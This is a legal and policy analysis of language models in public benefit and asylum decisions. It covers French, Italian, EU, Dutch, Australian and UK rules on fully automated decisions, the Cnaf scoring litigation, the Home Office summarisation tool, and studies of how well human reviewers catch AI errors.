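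In May 2018 a group of senators referred the resulting bill to the Conseil constitutionnel before it became law. The Conseil's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) sets out their objections. They argued that an authority that decides by algorithm alone gives up its power to assess each person's situation. They considered self-learning algorithms worse, because if a program can revise the rules it applies, the authority can't know which rules produced a given decision, and nobody can publish the rules in advance. They also argued that such a program is in effect making regulations, a power that the constitution gives mainly to the prime minister.

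The judges rejected these objections, largely by reading the statute narrowly. It allows an algorithm to assess a person's situation only under rules and criteria that the authority has defined in advance, and those rules must be the law in force. On that reading the authority has handed over no power to make regulations. The judges then relied on these guarantees:

- **Notice.** The duties in the administrative code to mention the algorithm in the decision, and to explain it on request, apply here too.
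- **Appeal.** The person can ask the authority to reconsider, and the authority may not then rely exclusively on the algorithm. If the case goes to court, the judge can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- **No sensitive data.** Software may not decide alone if it processes data on health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, trade union membership or sexual orientation, among others.
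- **Control.** The authority must master the processing and its changes, so that it can explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the processing to them.

The judges concluded from the duty of control that an algorithm able to revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of the authority may not be the sole basis of a decision. This conclusion works like a reservation, which the Conseil uses to uphold a statute only on a particular reading. It is not formally a reservation, because the operative part of the ruling upholds the provision without mentioning one. The distinction probably makes little difference in practice, since French courts must also follow the reasoning on which a ruling of the Conseil depends.

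Because of the notice requirement, an authority can't let an algorithm decide alone if disclosing how it works would reveal a secret on a particular statutory list. The list includes state security and the investigation of offences. Business secrets appear in a separate article of the code, so a model supplier's secrecy is less certain to trigger this bar, but it could still prevent the authority from giving the detailed explanation.

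### The penalty for a missing notice

Of these guarantees, only the notice has a penalty written into the statute. Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision that doesn't mention the algorithm has been void under what is now Article 47 of the 1978 act. French courts ordinarily overlook a procedural mistake unless it influenced the outcome or deprived the person of a guarantee, a test the Conseil d'État laid down in *Danthony* (2011). The express penalty should spare Ines that argument. She would have to show only that software alone refused her claim and that the letter didn't mention the algorithm. However, the authority could then refuse her again in a letter that does mention it.

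The penalty does not apply to decisions based only partly on algorithmic processing. These also need a notice, but if it is missing, a court would probably apply the *Danthony* test. An authority that forgot the notice therefore has an incentive to insist that an official took part.

A claimant also has to suspect that software was involved, and the notice that would have told her is missing. The Défenseur des droits receives few complaints about algorithms, because people contest the outcome of a decision and rarely see how the authority reached it. The penalty can even harm a claimant whom the software favoured, because a grant without the notice is also unlawful, and French law generally allows an authority to withdraw an unlawful favourable decision within four months.

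### When a language model revises its rules

Whether a language model can revise its own rules depends on how the authority runs it. If the authority downloads an open-weight model and runs the same copy on its own machines for two years, the weights never change, so the model cannot revise its rules. It may still refuse a claim in one run and grant it in the next, but this variation is random, and the probabilities stay the same. The Conseil constitutionnel's statement on self-revision should not bar such a system.

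The duty to control the processing "and its changes" doesn't depend on who makes the changes, so it also covers a supplier's updates to a hosted model. An authority could correctly argue that such an update isn't self-revision either, since the supplier's engineers made it, but that doesn't help the authority much. If it learns of an update from its claimants, it has plainly not controlled that update.

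An authority that has insisted on a dated version of the model can test an update by running old claims through it before switching. If the new version decides one claim in a hundred differently, a test on 100 randomly chosen claims has a 37 per cent chance of finding no difference (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). With 300 claims, the chance falls to about 5 per cent. Because a model's answers also vary by chance, the authority would have to run each claim several times on both versions. Officials would then have to read the claims that came out differently, since some of the changes may be improvements.

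A system with a memory of past cases is harder to defend. For example, the model might write itself a short note after each claim, and the software might add relevant notes to later prompts. In March the model refuses Marc's claim and writes, "Back pay counts as income in the month received." In April the note appears in the prompt for Ines's claim, and the model follows it. The model's weights have not changed, but the system now applies a rule that it wrote itself and that contradicts the law. This is very close to what the senators feared. The authority could keep such a memory lawful by having an official approve every note before the system reuses it, but officials would be approving hundreds of small rules, some of which would contradict each other.

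In the last arrangement, a system searches earlier decisions and puts the most similar ones into the prompt. A good argument for this is that officials are supposed to treat like cases alike. If people made the earlier decisions, someone has at least checked each one, but only as the answer to one claim, not as a rule for others. The search tool also determines which decisions count as similar. Because the collection grows every day, the same file may get a different answer in June than it would have in March. If the model's own decisions enter the collection, a mistake about back pay can spread from claim to claim. An authority could reduce these problems by using a dated collection of decisions that officials have selected as good examples.

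### An unchanged model can still fail

An authority that controls every change to its model must still explain the model's decisions. The downloaded model hasn't changed for two years, so the authority can prove which version refused Ines's claim, and it may have tested that version on thousands of files. But it must also explain in detail how the model processed her claim, and neither the weights nor the model's own account provides a faithful explanation.

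Rerunning the model with and without her letter might satisfy the GDPR. But the French statute requires the authority to explain "in detail" how it applied the processing to the person, and a refusal rate from reruns doesn't describe how the model treated the back pay in the run that produced the decision.

A system can also change its own rules and still be easy to explain. A simple program might reset its threshold for checking claims every night, using the previous month's results, and record each new value. Anyone could explain exactly why it selected a given file on a given day. But because the program would have revised its own rule, the authority could not let it decide alone unless the authority had validated the revisions.

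### Did parliament exclude deep learning?

The words about explaining in detail came from the bill's rapporteur in the Assemblée nationale. Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL237*, explained that this wording would prevent authorities from making automated decisions with algorithms they no longer control and can't explain, "such as deep learning algorithms". Language models use deep learning, so on this strict reading they are never allowed to decide alone, even if they are frozen.

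The permissive reading relies on the Conseil constitutionnel's wording. The judges excluded algorithms that revise their rules without control and validation, which implies that an authority may use a learning system if it controls and validates the revisions. Neither the judges nor the statute mentioned deep learning. A rapporteur's explanation of an amendment is evidence of what parliament meant, but it isn't law.

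The Défenseur des droits lists ways people can still steer a machine-learning system, which lends some support to the permissive reading, though it does not endorse that reading. People can define the system's objective, select and label the training data, and choose how to measure the results. An authority that trains its own model can do all of this, but one that buys a general-purpose language model has chosen neither the training data nor the labels, and can rely only on the prompt and its own tests. Lanna restates the duty of control without mentioning self-learning systems, which doesn't settle the question either.

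The permissive reading seems right about self-revision, because a ban on every system that learns would make the words "control and validation" pointless. But it doesn't remove the duty to explain, which is the stronger argument against a language model that decides alone. The judges also assumed that the authority defines the rules and criteria in advance. In the backdating case, the complaint on Ines's record made a refusal much more likely, although nobody had defined complaints as a criterion. Supporters of the permissive reading would need to explain how an authority can rule out such criteria when it can't list them.

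The Conseil again emphasised human control in May 2023, when it upheld the experimental use of algorithmic video surveillance around the Paris Olympics (decision 2023-850 DC). It did so partly because parliament had ensured that people would keep control over how the algorithms were developed, used and changed. Those systems only alerted an operator, so the ruling doesn't establish what an authority must be able to explain when software decides alone.

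### Sensitive data in free text

Ines attached a doctor's note when she asked for her supplement to be backdated, and an official signed the refusal. If the model had decided alone, a French court could have annulled the decision, even if it was correct, because the model had processed her health data.

Rule-based software avoids the problem because a form without a field for illness collects no data about illness. A language model is useful because it can read whatever people send, but people who ask for help often write about an operation, a pregnancy or a partner. A bank statement may show a subscription to a trade union or a donation to a mosque. The authority can't know whether a file contains such details until somebody or something has read it.

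The EU Court of Justice has also read the category of sensitive data broadly. In 2022 it held that publishing the name of a person's partner can disclose sensitive data, because the name may reveal sexual orientation (C-184/20). In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that if a company collects sensitive and other data together and can't separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the GDPR's prohibition, unless an exception applies (C-252/21). The French bar on fully automated decisions is a separate rule, but a court applying it could reasonably treat a forty-page file the same way. The Défenseur des droits warns that broad readings of "sensitive" could leave authorities less room to automate decisions.

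A program could remove the sensitive passages before the model reads the file. It would have to recognise that "I can only come on days when I don't have dialysis" concerns health, and it would be processing the data even by deleting them. If an official removed the passages instead, they would have to read the whole file, which is much of the work the authority wanted to save. Removal may also not be enough. The Défenseur des droits points out that a learning system can use one fact as a substitute for another. For example, tampon purchases suggest that a customer is a woman.

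A file without sensitive data can still lead to discrimination. Sex, single parenthood and economic hardship are protected grounds in French discrimination law, but they are not sensitive data, so software may use them without breaching the bar on sensitive data. Some of them are central to the dispute about the family-benefits score.

### The family-benefits score

The national family-benefits fund, the Cnaf, uses a statistical model to choose which claimants to check. According to the English-language court application from Amnesty International (2024), the model uses data about each claimant and their relatives to estimate, every month, the probability that the fund has overpaid the claimant, as a score between 0 and 1. By the application's count, this affects 32.3 million people, including 13.5 million children.

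Fifteen organisations asked the Cnaf's director to repeal the decision to use the model. The director did not reply, and under French law that silence became a refusal on 16 September 2024. The organisations challenged the refusal before the Conseil d'État a month later, in case 498440, according to a pleading published by ANAS, the social workers' association. Ten more organisations have since joined them.

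The parties disagree first about whether the score is a "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR. *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a pleading by La Quadrature du Net, the digital-rights group that leads the case, sets out both sides' arguments. The Cnaf argues that the score decides nothing, that inspectors don't see it, and that only an administrative act can be a decision. La Quadrature du Net replies that inspectors receive lists in order of score and that, according to November 2025 minutes of the Cnaf's own AI ethics committee, they check the files in the top 1 per cent almost exhaustively. It adds that if the score had no real effect on who gets checked, the Cnaf would have no good reason to process so much personal data to calculate it.

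The minutes are strong evidence for files at the top of the list, where the score works much like SCHUFA's. They are weaker evidence for the millions of people lower down, who mostly avoid checks because of their scores. The court would also have to find that being selected for a check affects someone as significantly as a legal decision does, even though a check is not yet a demand for money.

The Cnaf's argument about administrative acts could also work against it. French law lifts the ban on automated decisions only for individual administrative decisions. If the court held that the score was a decision under the GDPR but not an administrative decision under French law, the exception would not cover the score. If the score was both, it would need the notice, and omitting the notice would make the score void. The Défenseur des droits had already asked in 2024 whether SCHUFA meant that France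 should clarify which decisions its statute covers.

The claimants also allege discrimination. A study by the Cnaf's statistics department compared the 5 per cent of benefit recipients with the highest scores with all recipients in 2024. La Quadrature du Net says it shows that people on minimum-income benefit, housing benefit and the allowance for disabled children, among others, are over-represented in the highest-scoring group. The Cnaf disputes that its own study is reliable enough to prove discrimination, but acknowledges that the targeting tends "by construction" to affect low-income households more than wealthier ones, though it selects households with no income less often. It defends the model's use of family characteristics by saying they are indispensable for calculating benefits. La Quadrature du Net answers that using a characteristic to calculate a benefit is different from using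 it to select people for checks. That distinction seems sound, although it doesn't show that every difference in selection is unlawful.

### Which version is on trial?

The Cnaf replaced the model during the case. On 15 January 2026 it published a new version, which it had been using since the start of the month. Five days later, according to La Quadrature du Net, it filed a pleading that still defended the secrecy of the current source code and didn't mention the publication. The Cnaf presents the new model as a more transparent way of targeting checks.

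The new model is far easier to explain than a language model. It calculates one score for the months in which the fund used its monthly income data and another for the remaining months, then combines the two in a weighted score. The Cnaf published the four programs that do this, with the coefficient for each characteristic. A coefficient b multiplies the odds of an overpayment by exp(b), the odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 raises a 5 per cent risk to about 9.5 per cent. A claimant who knows her own data can redo the calculation. People also appear to have made and approved the change to this model. The Cnaf has set up an ethics committee, which includes claimants' associations, and has drawn up a charter on algorithms and AI. The case is therefore unlikely to settle what counts as self-revision.

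The case may settle how a court deals with an update. The claimants mainly want the court to annul the refusal to repeal the model. If that fails, they ask it to repeal the decision to use the model, on the ground that the new version has made that decision unlawful. They rely on a 2021 ruling, *ELENA*, in which the Conseil d'État held that a judge can repeal a regulation that has become unlawful because circumstances changed after its adoption. The court may well examine the new model either way, because since a 2019 ruling it has judged a refusal to repeal a regulation by the situation on the day it rules.

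This approach prevents an authority from escaping review by switching models, but it doesn't help someone whom the Cnaf selected for a check in 2024. That person needs the old model's coefficients. La Quadrature du Net formally requested them on 28 January, but the Cnaf had not disclosed them when the group filed its February pleading.

La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reported in January that written submissions would close at the end of the month and that the group expected a spring hearing. The group wants the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice, whose answer would apply across the EU. It is unclear whether the Conseil d'État has since ruled.

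## Human review and whether reviewers catch the errors

An authority can avoid most of the French limits on software that decides alone by having an official sign every decision. Whether this helps Ines depends on what the official does before signing. If a draft refusal counts her back pay in the month she received it, the official has to open the payslips and the letter, know that the law counts money by the date she earned it, and correct the result.

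### What a reviewer needs

Human review means that an official examines a case and is able and entitled to reach a different result from the software. The official needs access to the file, because someone who has only the model's summary may spot a contradiction in it but can't tell that it leaves out a letter. They need to know housing law and the ways language models go wrong, such as inventing a savings limit. They need enough time to read forty pages. They also need the authority to reject the draft, preferably without having to fill in a form that isn't required for approving it.

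Lawmakers and courts have written a good deal about reviewers' authority and competence but very little about how much time reviewers get, even though agencies buy the software to save time.

### From the teachers' transfers to Law 132

The Italian requirement comes from the Consiglio di Stato's December 2019 judgment on the teacher transfers (8472/2019). Drawing on Article 22 of the GDPR, the court held that an algorithm must not be the sole basis for a decision. The process must include a person who can check, confirm or reject the automated result. Italian lawyers call this principle non-exclusivity. The court compared it to what engineers call a "human in the loop", where a machine has to interact with a person to produce its result. The teachers won on the ground of knowability, so the court did not have to decide how much checking would have been enough.

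Article 30 of the 2023 procurement code repeats the principle almost word for word. It again requires a human contribution "capable" of checking the decision, according to the text reproduced in training material from ANCI Marche (2026), a regional association of Italian municipalities. An authority could argue that an official who had the power to check the decision but never used it meets this requirement.

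Article 14 of Law 132/2025, the Italian AI statute of September 2025, goes further. Public administrations may use AI only to support their decisions, and must respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person, who alone remains responsible for the result. They must also make the use of AI traceable and train the people who use it, but must do all this with the staff, equipment and money they already have. If an authority adopts a model to handle more files with the same staff, the time for careful reading has to come out of the time the model saves.

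Sole responsibility can also work against the official. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. An official who signs sixty drafts a day because a manager expects it is in that position. Article 14 makes the official answerable but does not limit the number of drafts.

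In 2026 the regional court in Rome, TAR Lazio, gave the requirement a broader legal basis in judgment 1895. In the passage ANCI Marche quotes, the court said that automated procedures cannot leave out the "reserve of humanity" (*riserva di umanità*), the doctrine that people must make some public decisions themselves. It based the need for human control on the constitutional principles of equality, the right of defence, impartiality and sound administration. It also relied on the 1990 law on administrative procedure, which requires reasons that people can understand and verify, and on the code governing digital administration.

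This basis matters because Article 22 of the GDPR protects only individuals, and only against solely automated decisions. The constitution and the procedure law also protect companies, and they apply whether or not an official signed. Ines could therefore argue that human control must be real in an assisted decision too. The authority would reply that the court was writing about automated decisions, and the quoted passage doesn't specify what an official has to do with a draft. According to ANCI Marche, a court can annul a decision that lacks the reserve of humanity. The doctrine also came up in TAR Marche's judgment 758 of 2026, about a report that AI may have helped to write.

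### Supervision or a person's own decision

Italian lawyers disagree about what the reserve of humanity requires. On the weaker reading, software may produce the result as long as an official can check and reverse it. On the stronger reading, the official must make the decision and may use software only for information.

The 2019 judgments favour supervision. The Consiglio di Stato wanted authorities to automate large numbers of standardised claims, which would make little sense if an official had to decide each one afresh. Rossa's *Note sul principio di non esclusività algoritmica* links the reserve of humanity to non-exclusivity and treats it as a guiding criterion for the use of AI, which also sounds more like a standard for supervision than a ban. Supervision is also more practical, because an official who recalculates ten thousand averages by hand will get some of them wrong.

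The stronger reading has a precedent in the teachers' litigation, where TAR Lazio held in 2018 that even perfect software could never fully replace the judgement of an official who investigates a case. The Consiglio di Stato was more welcoming to automation the following year, but the wording of Law 132 is closer to the older view. It requires the authority to respect a person's "decision-making power", which presumably means that the person must make a decision. Ragone, in *Principio antropocentrico, riserva di umanità e decisione algoritmica*, traces the doctrine from non-binding European documents into the AI Act and Law 132. On that account, the doctrine now has a basis in legislation as well as in judges' passing remarks.

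The readings can partly be reconciled, because Law 132 uses the EU AI Act's definition of AI. According to the Act's preamble, that definition does not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. Software that averages payslips can therefore still make decisions under supervision, as the 2019 judgments allow, but a language model may only support a person who decides. This seems to be the best reading of the current law. It also fits what claimants need, since they mostly need a person for judgments, such as whether an illness excuses a late application, and much less for arithmetic.

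However, the stronger reading depends on good evidence that an official made the decision. Suppose an official signs Ines's refusal four minutes after the draft appeared. The signature looks the same whether or not the official thought about the claim. A case log could record which documents the official opened and when, so a court could see that nobody opened the letter. Staff may object to such detailed monitoring, and an official can open a document without reading it, but the authority would find it hard to explain why the letter was never opened.

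### The European rules

An official's involvement can take a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, but in guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that a token gesture is not enough. The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Nobody can do that for a forty-page file in four minutes, yet these criteria don't include time for the review.

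The AI Act regulates the system and the organisation rather than the individual decision. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. "Support" might include time. The Act is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera, where at least two people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

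Most of these duties won't apply to the uses discussed here before December 2027, and authorities may believe that their systems aren't covered anyway. In a survey summarised by ANCI Marche, 45 Italian public bodies reported 120 AI projects and classified 95 per cent of them as not high-risk. Many of these may well be harmless, but an authority that wrongly classifies its benefits model as not high-risk will not organise the oversight that Article 14 of the Act requires.

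The EU Court of Justice has come closest to describing the reviewer's work in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19, 2022), a case about air passenger data. Police units automatically compare this data with criteria meant to pick out possible terrorists and serious criminals. The court held that staff must examine every match individually, by non-automated means, and that states must give them clear and precise rules for doing so. It also warned that an opaque AI system might make it impossible to understand why the program produced a match.

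In 2018 and 2019, staff who examined the matches found that at least five out of six were wrong. Human review caught these errors under favourable conditions, because staff who know that most alerts are false have good reason to doubt the next one. An official who has just reviewed fifty good drafts has much less reason to doubt the next.

### What Dutch and Australian courts have required

The Dutch rulings on nitrogen and house prices require an authority to disclose enough for someone to contest what the software produced, but they don't require an official to check the software first. The Dutch statute that implements the GDPR lets authorities make automated decisions that aren't based on profiling when a legal obligation or public task makes this necessary. Ines, like anyone else, would get human review only afterwards, and only if she lodged an objection.

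The most demanding Dutch ruling on human involvement concerns a private company, Uber, which had cut off several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that employees had reviewed the cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam court of appeal held that it had not shown that their part was much more than symbolic. A public authority that tells a Dutch court that an official looked at a decision should also expect to be asked what the official did.

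Australian courts have no doctrine of human review, but they ask whether the person given a power by statute considered what the statute requires. In *Plaintiff M1/2021* (2022), the High Court explained that a decision-maker who must consider someone's representations has to read, identify, understand and evaluate them. But in *McQueen* (2024), it held that a minister may rely on a departmental summary of such representations. The minister in that case had refused to restore a man's visa after reading a departmental brief instead of the man's own submissions, which the Federal Court thought the minister should have read.

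An official who relies on a language model's summary could cite *McQueen* to justify doing so. If the summary omits something important, the decision is still unlawful under *Peko-Wallsend*, but an official who reads only the summary can't know about the omission. In Australia, lawfulness can therefore depend on whether the summary is accurate, and no judgment requires anyone to compare it with the file. How well this works depends on how accurate such summaries are and whether officials notice the errors.

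### A pilot without the bad summaries

The best-documented language model in casework is used by the British Home Office, the interior ministry, which decides asylum claims. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool condenses interview transcripts, which can be fifty pages or longer, into short documents for caseworkers. A second tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official information about conditions in the claimant's country.

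The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a test of the summaries in two of the department's decision-making units, which it chose because they were available. In May and June 2024, 60 caseworkers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. Participants logged their own times, for 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Those with the tool took an average of 23 minutes (32 per cent) less to review a transcript, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72.

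The department also examined a sample of the decisions and found that a similar proportion met its quality standard in both groups. It concluded that the tool made decisions neither better nor worse. But technical specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it, and withdrew 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore measured how caseworkers use summaries that specialists have already approved, and could not show whether caseworkers would have caught the bad ones.

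There is even less evidence on over-reliance. The researchers interviewed 11 users, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decision. But shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment were just as sure that the position of the stockings had not influenced them, although it had. In the survey after the first phase, which 26 people answered, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent thought it gave the right amount of information. Twenty-three per cent, or about six people, were not fully confident in it. To keep the pilot simple, the designers had also left out references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search fifty pages for its source.

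The evaluation acknowledged most of these limits. It recommended fixing the known problems before a full rollout, then monitoring accuracy and evaluating the tool again on a larger scale.

### Two hundred and three checks

The summarisation tool became operational on 27 April 2026, according to *Asylum*, a written answer to parliament by the responsible minister (Norris, 2026). Much of what is known about its use since then comes from *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which the digital-rights organisation Open Rights Group published in October after a six-month investigation. Two members of parliament helped by putting eleven written questions to ministers, and the group also used two ministerial letters and replies to freedom-of-information requests. The group reports that both tools run on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, so newer models might well make fewer errors.

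In June, the information regulator upheld the department's refusal to release more about the pilot's evaluation, because the material concerned the formulation of policy and information given in confidence (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026). The department also refused to disclose the prompt.

Between April and July, the department's specialists checked 203 summaries. Open Rights Group estimates that this was 0.3 per cent of the total, but nobody outside the department knows the total. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* shows that the figure is based on an estimate of 70,000 cases. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reaches that estimate by multiplying an average of 17,515 cases a month by four. The tool started at the end of April,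 so it would be fairer to multiply by three, which gives about 52,500 cases and a share of 0.4 per cent. Some of those cases may also not have produced a summary.

A random sample of 203 summaries gives an almost equally precise estimate of how often the tool fails whether it comes from 50,000 summaries or 500,000. But checking so small a share leaves claimants much less protected. In the pilot, a specialist checked every summary before use, and now more than 99 in 100 probably reach a caseworker without that check.

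Illingworth reports that 139 of the 203 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 with no published result. Summaries that failed or that a checker flagged went to a second review, where 30 of the 56 failed. The second review covered 11 more summaries than the 45 that first failed, so flagged summaries may account for 11 of the 19 with no published result.

If the sample was random, the 45 failures imply a true failure rate of 22 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 17 to 28 per cent. If only the 30 failures at the second review count, the rate is 15 per cent (about 11 to 20). But Open Rights Group calls the checks "dip sampling", which means pulling out a few cases to look at and need not be random. The intervals don't account for bias in how cases were chosen. The true rate could be much lower if specialists looked mainly at summaries that someone had complained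 about, or higher if they looked at short and simple interviews.

The marking scheme matters as much as the sample. Illingworth quotes the department's explanation that a summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency, meaning factual agreement with the interview. Checkers also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone does not fail a summary. An accurate summary that omits the claimant's account of her arrest could therefore still pass if the checker found it useful for getting to know the case. The omission of Ines's letter is the same kind of error, and it decides the outcome of her claim.

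Open Rights Group concludes that the error rate is higher than in the pilot. The figures suggest this, but the pilot's 9 per cent counted summaries that were inaccurate or had missing information, while the later checks applied a different test. A failed summary also doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong decision, because the caseworker may have read the transcript and noticed the problem.

### The department's reply

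The department relies mainly on that possibility in its defence, which ministers set out before the October findings appeared. Norris told parliament that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence before deciding one. Regular quality checks include whether the caseworker considered every document submitted. In another answer that day, Norris said of the policy search tool that the department logs caseworkers' questions and can audit them, and that staff can report problems to a dedicated inbox.

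If caseworkers read the whole transcript, a bad summary does little harm, but it is less clear how they save 23 minutes. People read a long document faster when they already know what it is about, and several users in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, so Illingworth goes too far in arguing that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. Still, the department measured the saving in minutes spent reviewing transcripts, and some of it probably came from people skimming pages. Nobody has published a test that separates the time saved by reading faster from the time saved by reading less.

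According to Illingworth, the quality checks cover whether the caseworker considered the evidence, but not the summary. The inbox is no better as a check, since it received only seven reports in four months. If there were 50,000 summaries and even one in twenty was faulty, caseworkers received 2,500 faulty ones. Most people never write to such an inbox, so the seven reports don't show whether caseworkers caught the errors.

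Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which the group had commissioned earlier in the year, concluded that using the tools is probably unlawful. The Electronic Immigration Network's summary highlights that both tools give the caseworker new text instead of just sorting what the claimant said. The lawyers also found that no safeguard requires caseworkers to compare that text with its source, and that applicants have no chance to correct it. No court has ruled on these arguments, and the obligation to read all the evidence at least partly answers the one about comparing the text with its source.

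Denying claimants any chance to correct the summary is harder to defend. A claimant knows what she said in the interview and would notice within minutes that the summary leaves out her arrest. The department lets claimants correct the interview record, but it does not tell them that AI helped to process their claim or show them the summary. Sending the summary to the claimant or her lawyer for comment before the decision would delay some cases, but it would add a reviewer who knows the facts better than any official and has a strong interest in getting them right. An authority could do the same for Ines by sending her one page and giving her a week to comment.

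### The people doing the reviewing

British caseworkers may lack the time or competence to check a model, for reasons unrelated to AI. Tuckett, the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, found in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) that the main decision-making units had missed their quality target for more than two years. The target was for three quarters of interviews and decisions to receive one of the two best scores. Tuckett blamed a focus on productivity, hurried recruitment with lower entry standards, and shortened training that did not make up for new recruits' lack of experience. The inspection was in the second half of 2025, before the summaries reached every caseworker.

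In 2024 only 52 per cent of decisions met the department's own standards, according to the Asylum Information Database's *Regular procedure*. The National Audit Office reported significant or "fail" errors in 42 per cent of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025. These figures measure how well caseworkers handled a claim, not how often they reached the wrong outcome. Caseworkers who make so many mistakes unaided need help, and a decent summary might provide it, but the rule that they must read everything works only if these same overstretched people follow it.

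The department's totals do not show the promised increase in speed. Open Rights Group found, according to the Electronic Immigration Network, that monthly initial decisions since April 2026 were about 42 per cent lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29 per cent. Changes in staffing, policy or the mix of cases could explain this, so the figures don't show that the tool slowed anyone down. They do suggest that 23 minutes of reading was not holding up asylum decisions.

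### Experiments with planted errors

Researchers can test whether reviewers catch errors by planting some. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 American primary-care doctors a simulated inbox of patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained errors that could have harmed the patient. On average, the doctors missed about two thirds of these errors. Depending on the draft, between 35 and 45 per cent of the doctors sent the faulty reply unedited. Their position was similar to that of an official who signs a drafted refusal, as they were qualified, had the patient's record and were free to rewrite the reply. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 20 participants, and no real patients were at risk in the simulation.

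Training doesn't seem to eliminate automation bias. In a trial by Qazi and colleagues (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with access to advice from a language model. All had completed 20 hours of AI training. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. The AI Act's requirement that overseers "remain aware" of automation bias is sensible, but these doctors had more preparation than most benefits officials will get, and the errors still made them less accurate.

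The experiment closest to Ines's claim involved people who help others apply for benefits. Gosciak and colleagues (2026) gave caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles difficult questions about food assistance. Without help, they answered 49 per cent correctly. Others saw suggestions from a chatbot whose accuracy the researchers varied from 53 to 100 per cent. The best versions raised caseworkers' accuracy by 27 percentage points. But wrong suggestions cut the share of correct answers by about two thirds even on easy questions, because caseworkers who would have known the answer gave it up when the chatbot disagreed. Caseworkers also rejected some correct suggestions, which is why their own accuracy rose little as the chatbot's approached 100 per cent.

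That study supports both sides. A good model made weak decision-makers considerably better, which benefits claimants, but its mistakes still got through. The decision-makers sometimes cancelled out the model's mistakes and sometimes added their own, so they acted more as another source of error than as a filter.

Small features of the review task can affect how many errors people catch. In an experiment by Beck and colleagues (2025), 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. Participants were more likely to accept wrong suggestions when they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged. Those who were already sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked it. The task was simpler than deciding a benefit claim, but the first finding plausibly applies to office work too. If approving a draft takes one click and rejecting it means writing a new letter, officials are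 likely to approve more drafts than they should.

Some evidence also suggests that officials don't give algorithms special authority. In three studies in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people deferred more to a prediction from an algorithm than to the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants may have been more careful than usual because they took part soon after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities, partly relying on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. The result also doesn't show that officials would notice an error in a computer's draft, since people can trust a colleague's draft too much as well.

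Having the model check the human looks more promising. In a 2025 study by Korom and colleagues, from OpenAI and the Kenyan clinic operator Penda Health, clinicians in 15 clinics made their own notes and decisions while a language model checked them in the background and flagged possible mistakes. The study covered 39,849 patient visits. Doctors who rated a sample of the visits found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. Many clinicians ignored the alerts at first, and the clinics had to coach them to respond. The results should be read with some caution because OpenAI makes the model.

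In Ines's case, the official would read the file and decide, and the model would then flag that the decision doesn't mention the back pay. If the model misses the letter, the official may still have seen it. This arrangement also satisfies the stronger reading of the reserve of humanity, with no need to argue about whether signing a decision counts as making it. But it saves no reading time, so it will appeal mainly to authorities that care more about better decisions than faster ones.

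### A thousand claims

A simple calculation shows what is at stake in the choice. Suppose Ines's authority receives *N* claims, the model's draft has the wrong outcome in a share *e* of them, and officials catch a share *d* of the wrong drafts. The number of wrong decisions that go out is

wrong decisions = N × e × (1 − d)

If an official needs *u* minutes to decide a claim unaided and *r* minutes to review a draft, the authority saves *N* × (*u* − *r*) / 60 hours over *N* claims.

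Suppose there are 1,000 claims. Officials working alone take 50 minutes per claim and get 5 per cent wrong, while the model gets 8 per cent wrong. These figures and the detection rates in the table are invented, except for the one-third rate for a quick read, which comes from the doctors in Biro's study.

| How the authority works | Minutes per file | Errors caught | Wrong decisions | Hours saved |
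|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official alone | 50 | – | 50 | 0 |
| Draft goes out unread | 0 | None of 80 | 80 | 833 |
| Official reads the draft | 10 | One third | 53 | 667 |
| Official checks the draft against the file | 30 | Three quarters | 20 | 333 |
| Official decides first, then compares the draft | 55 | Nine tenths | 8 | −83 |

Reviewers here have to catch at least 37.5 per cent of the wrong drafts (1 − 5/8) to do no worse than officials alone. A quick read catches slightly fewer than that, but it saves twice as many hours as a proper check, so a manager who sees only the hours will prefer it. In either case, the authority's records would show that an official had approved every decision.

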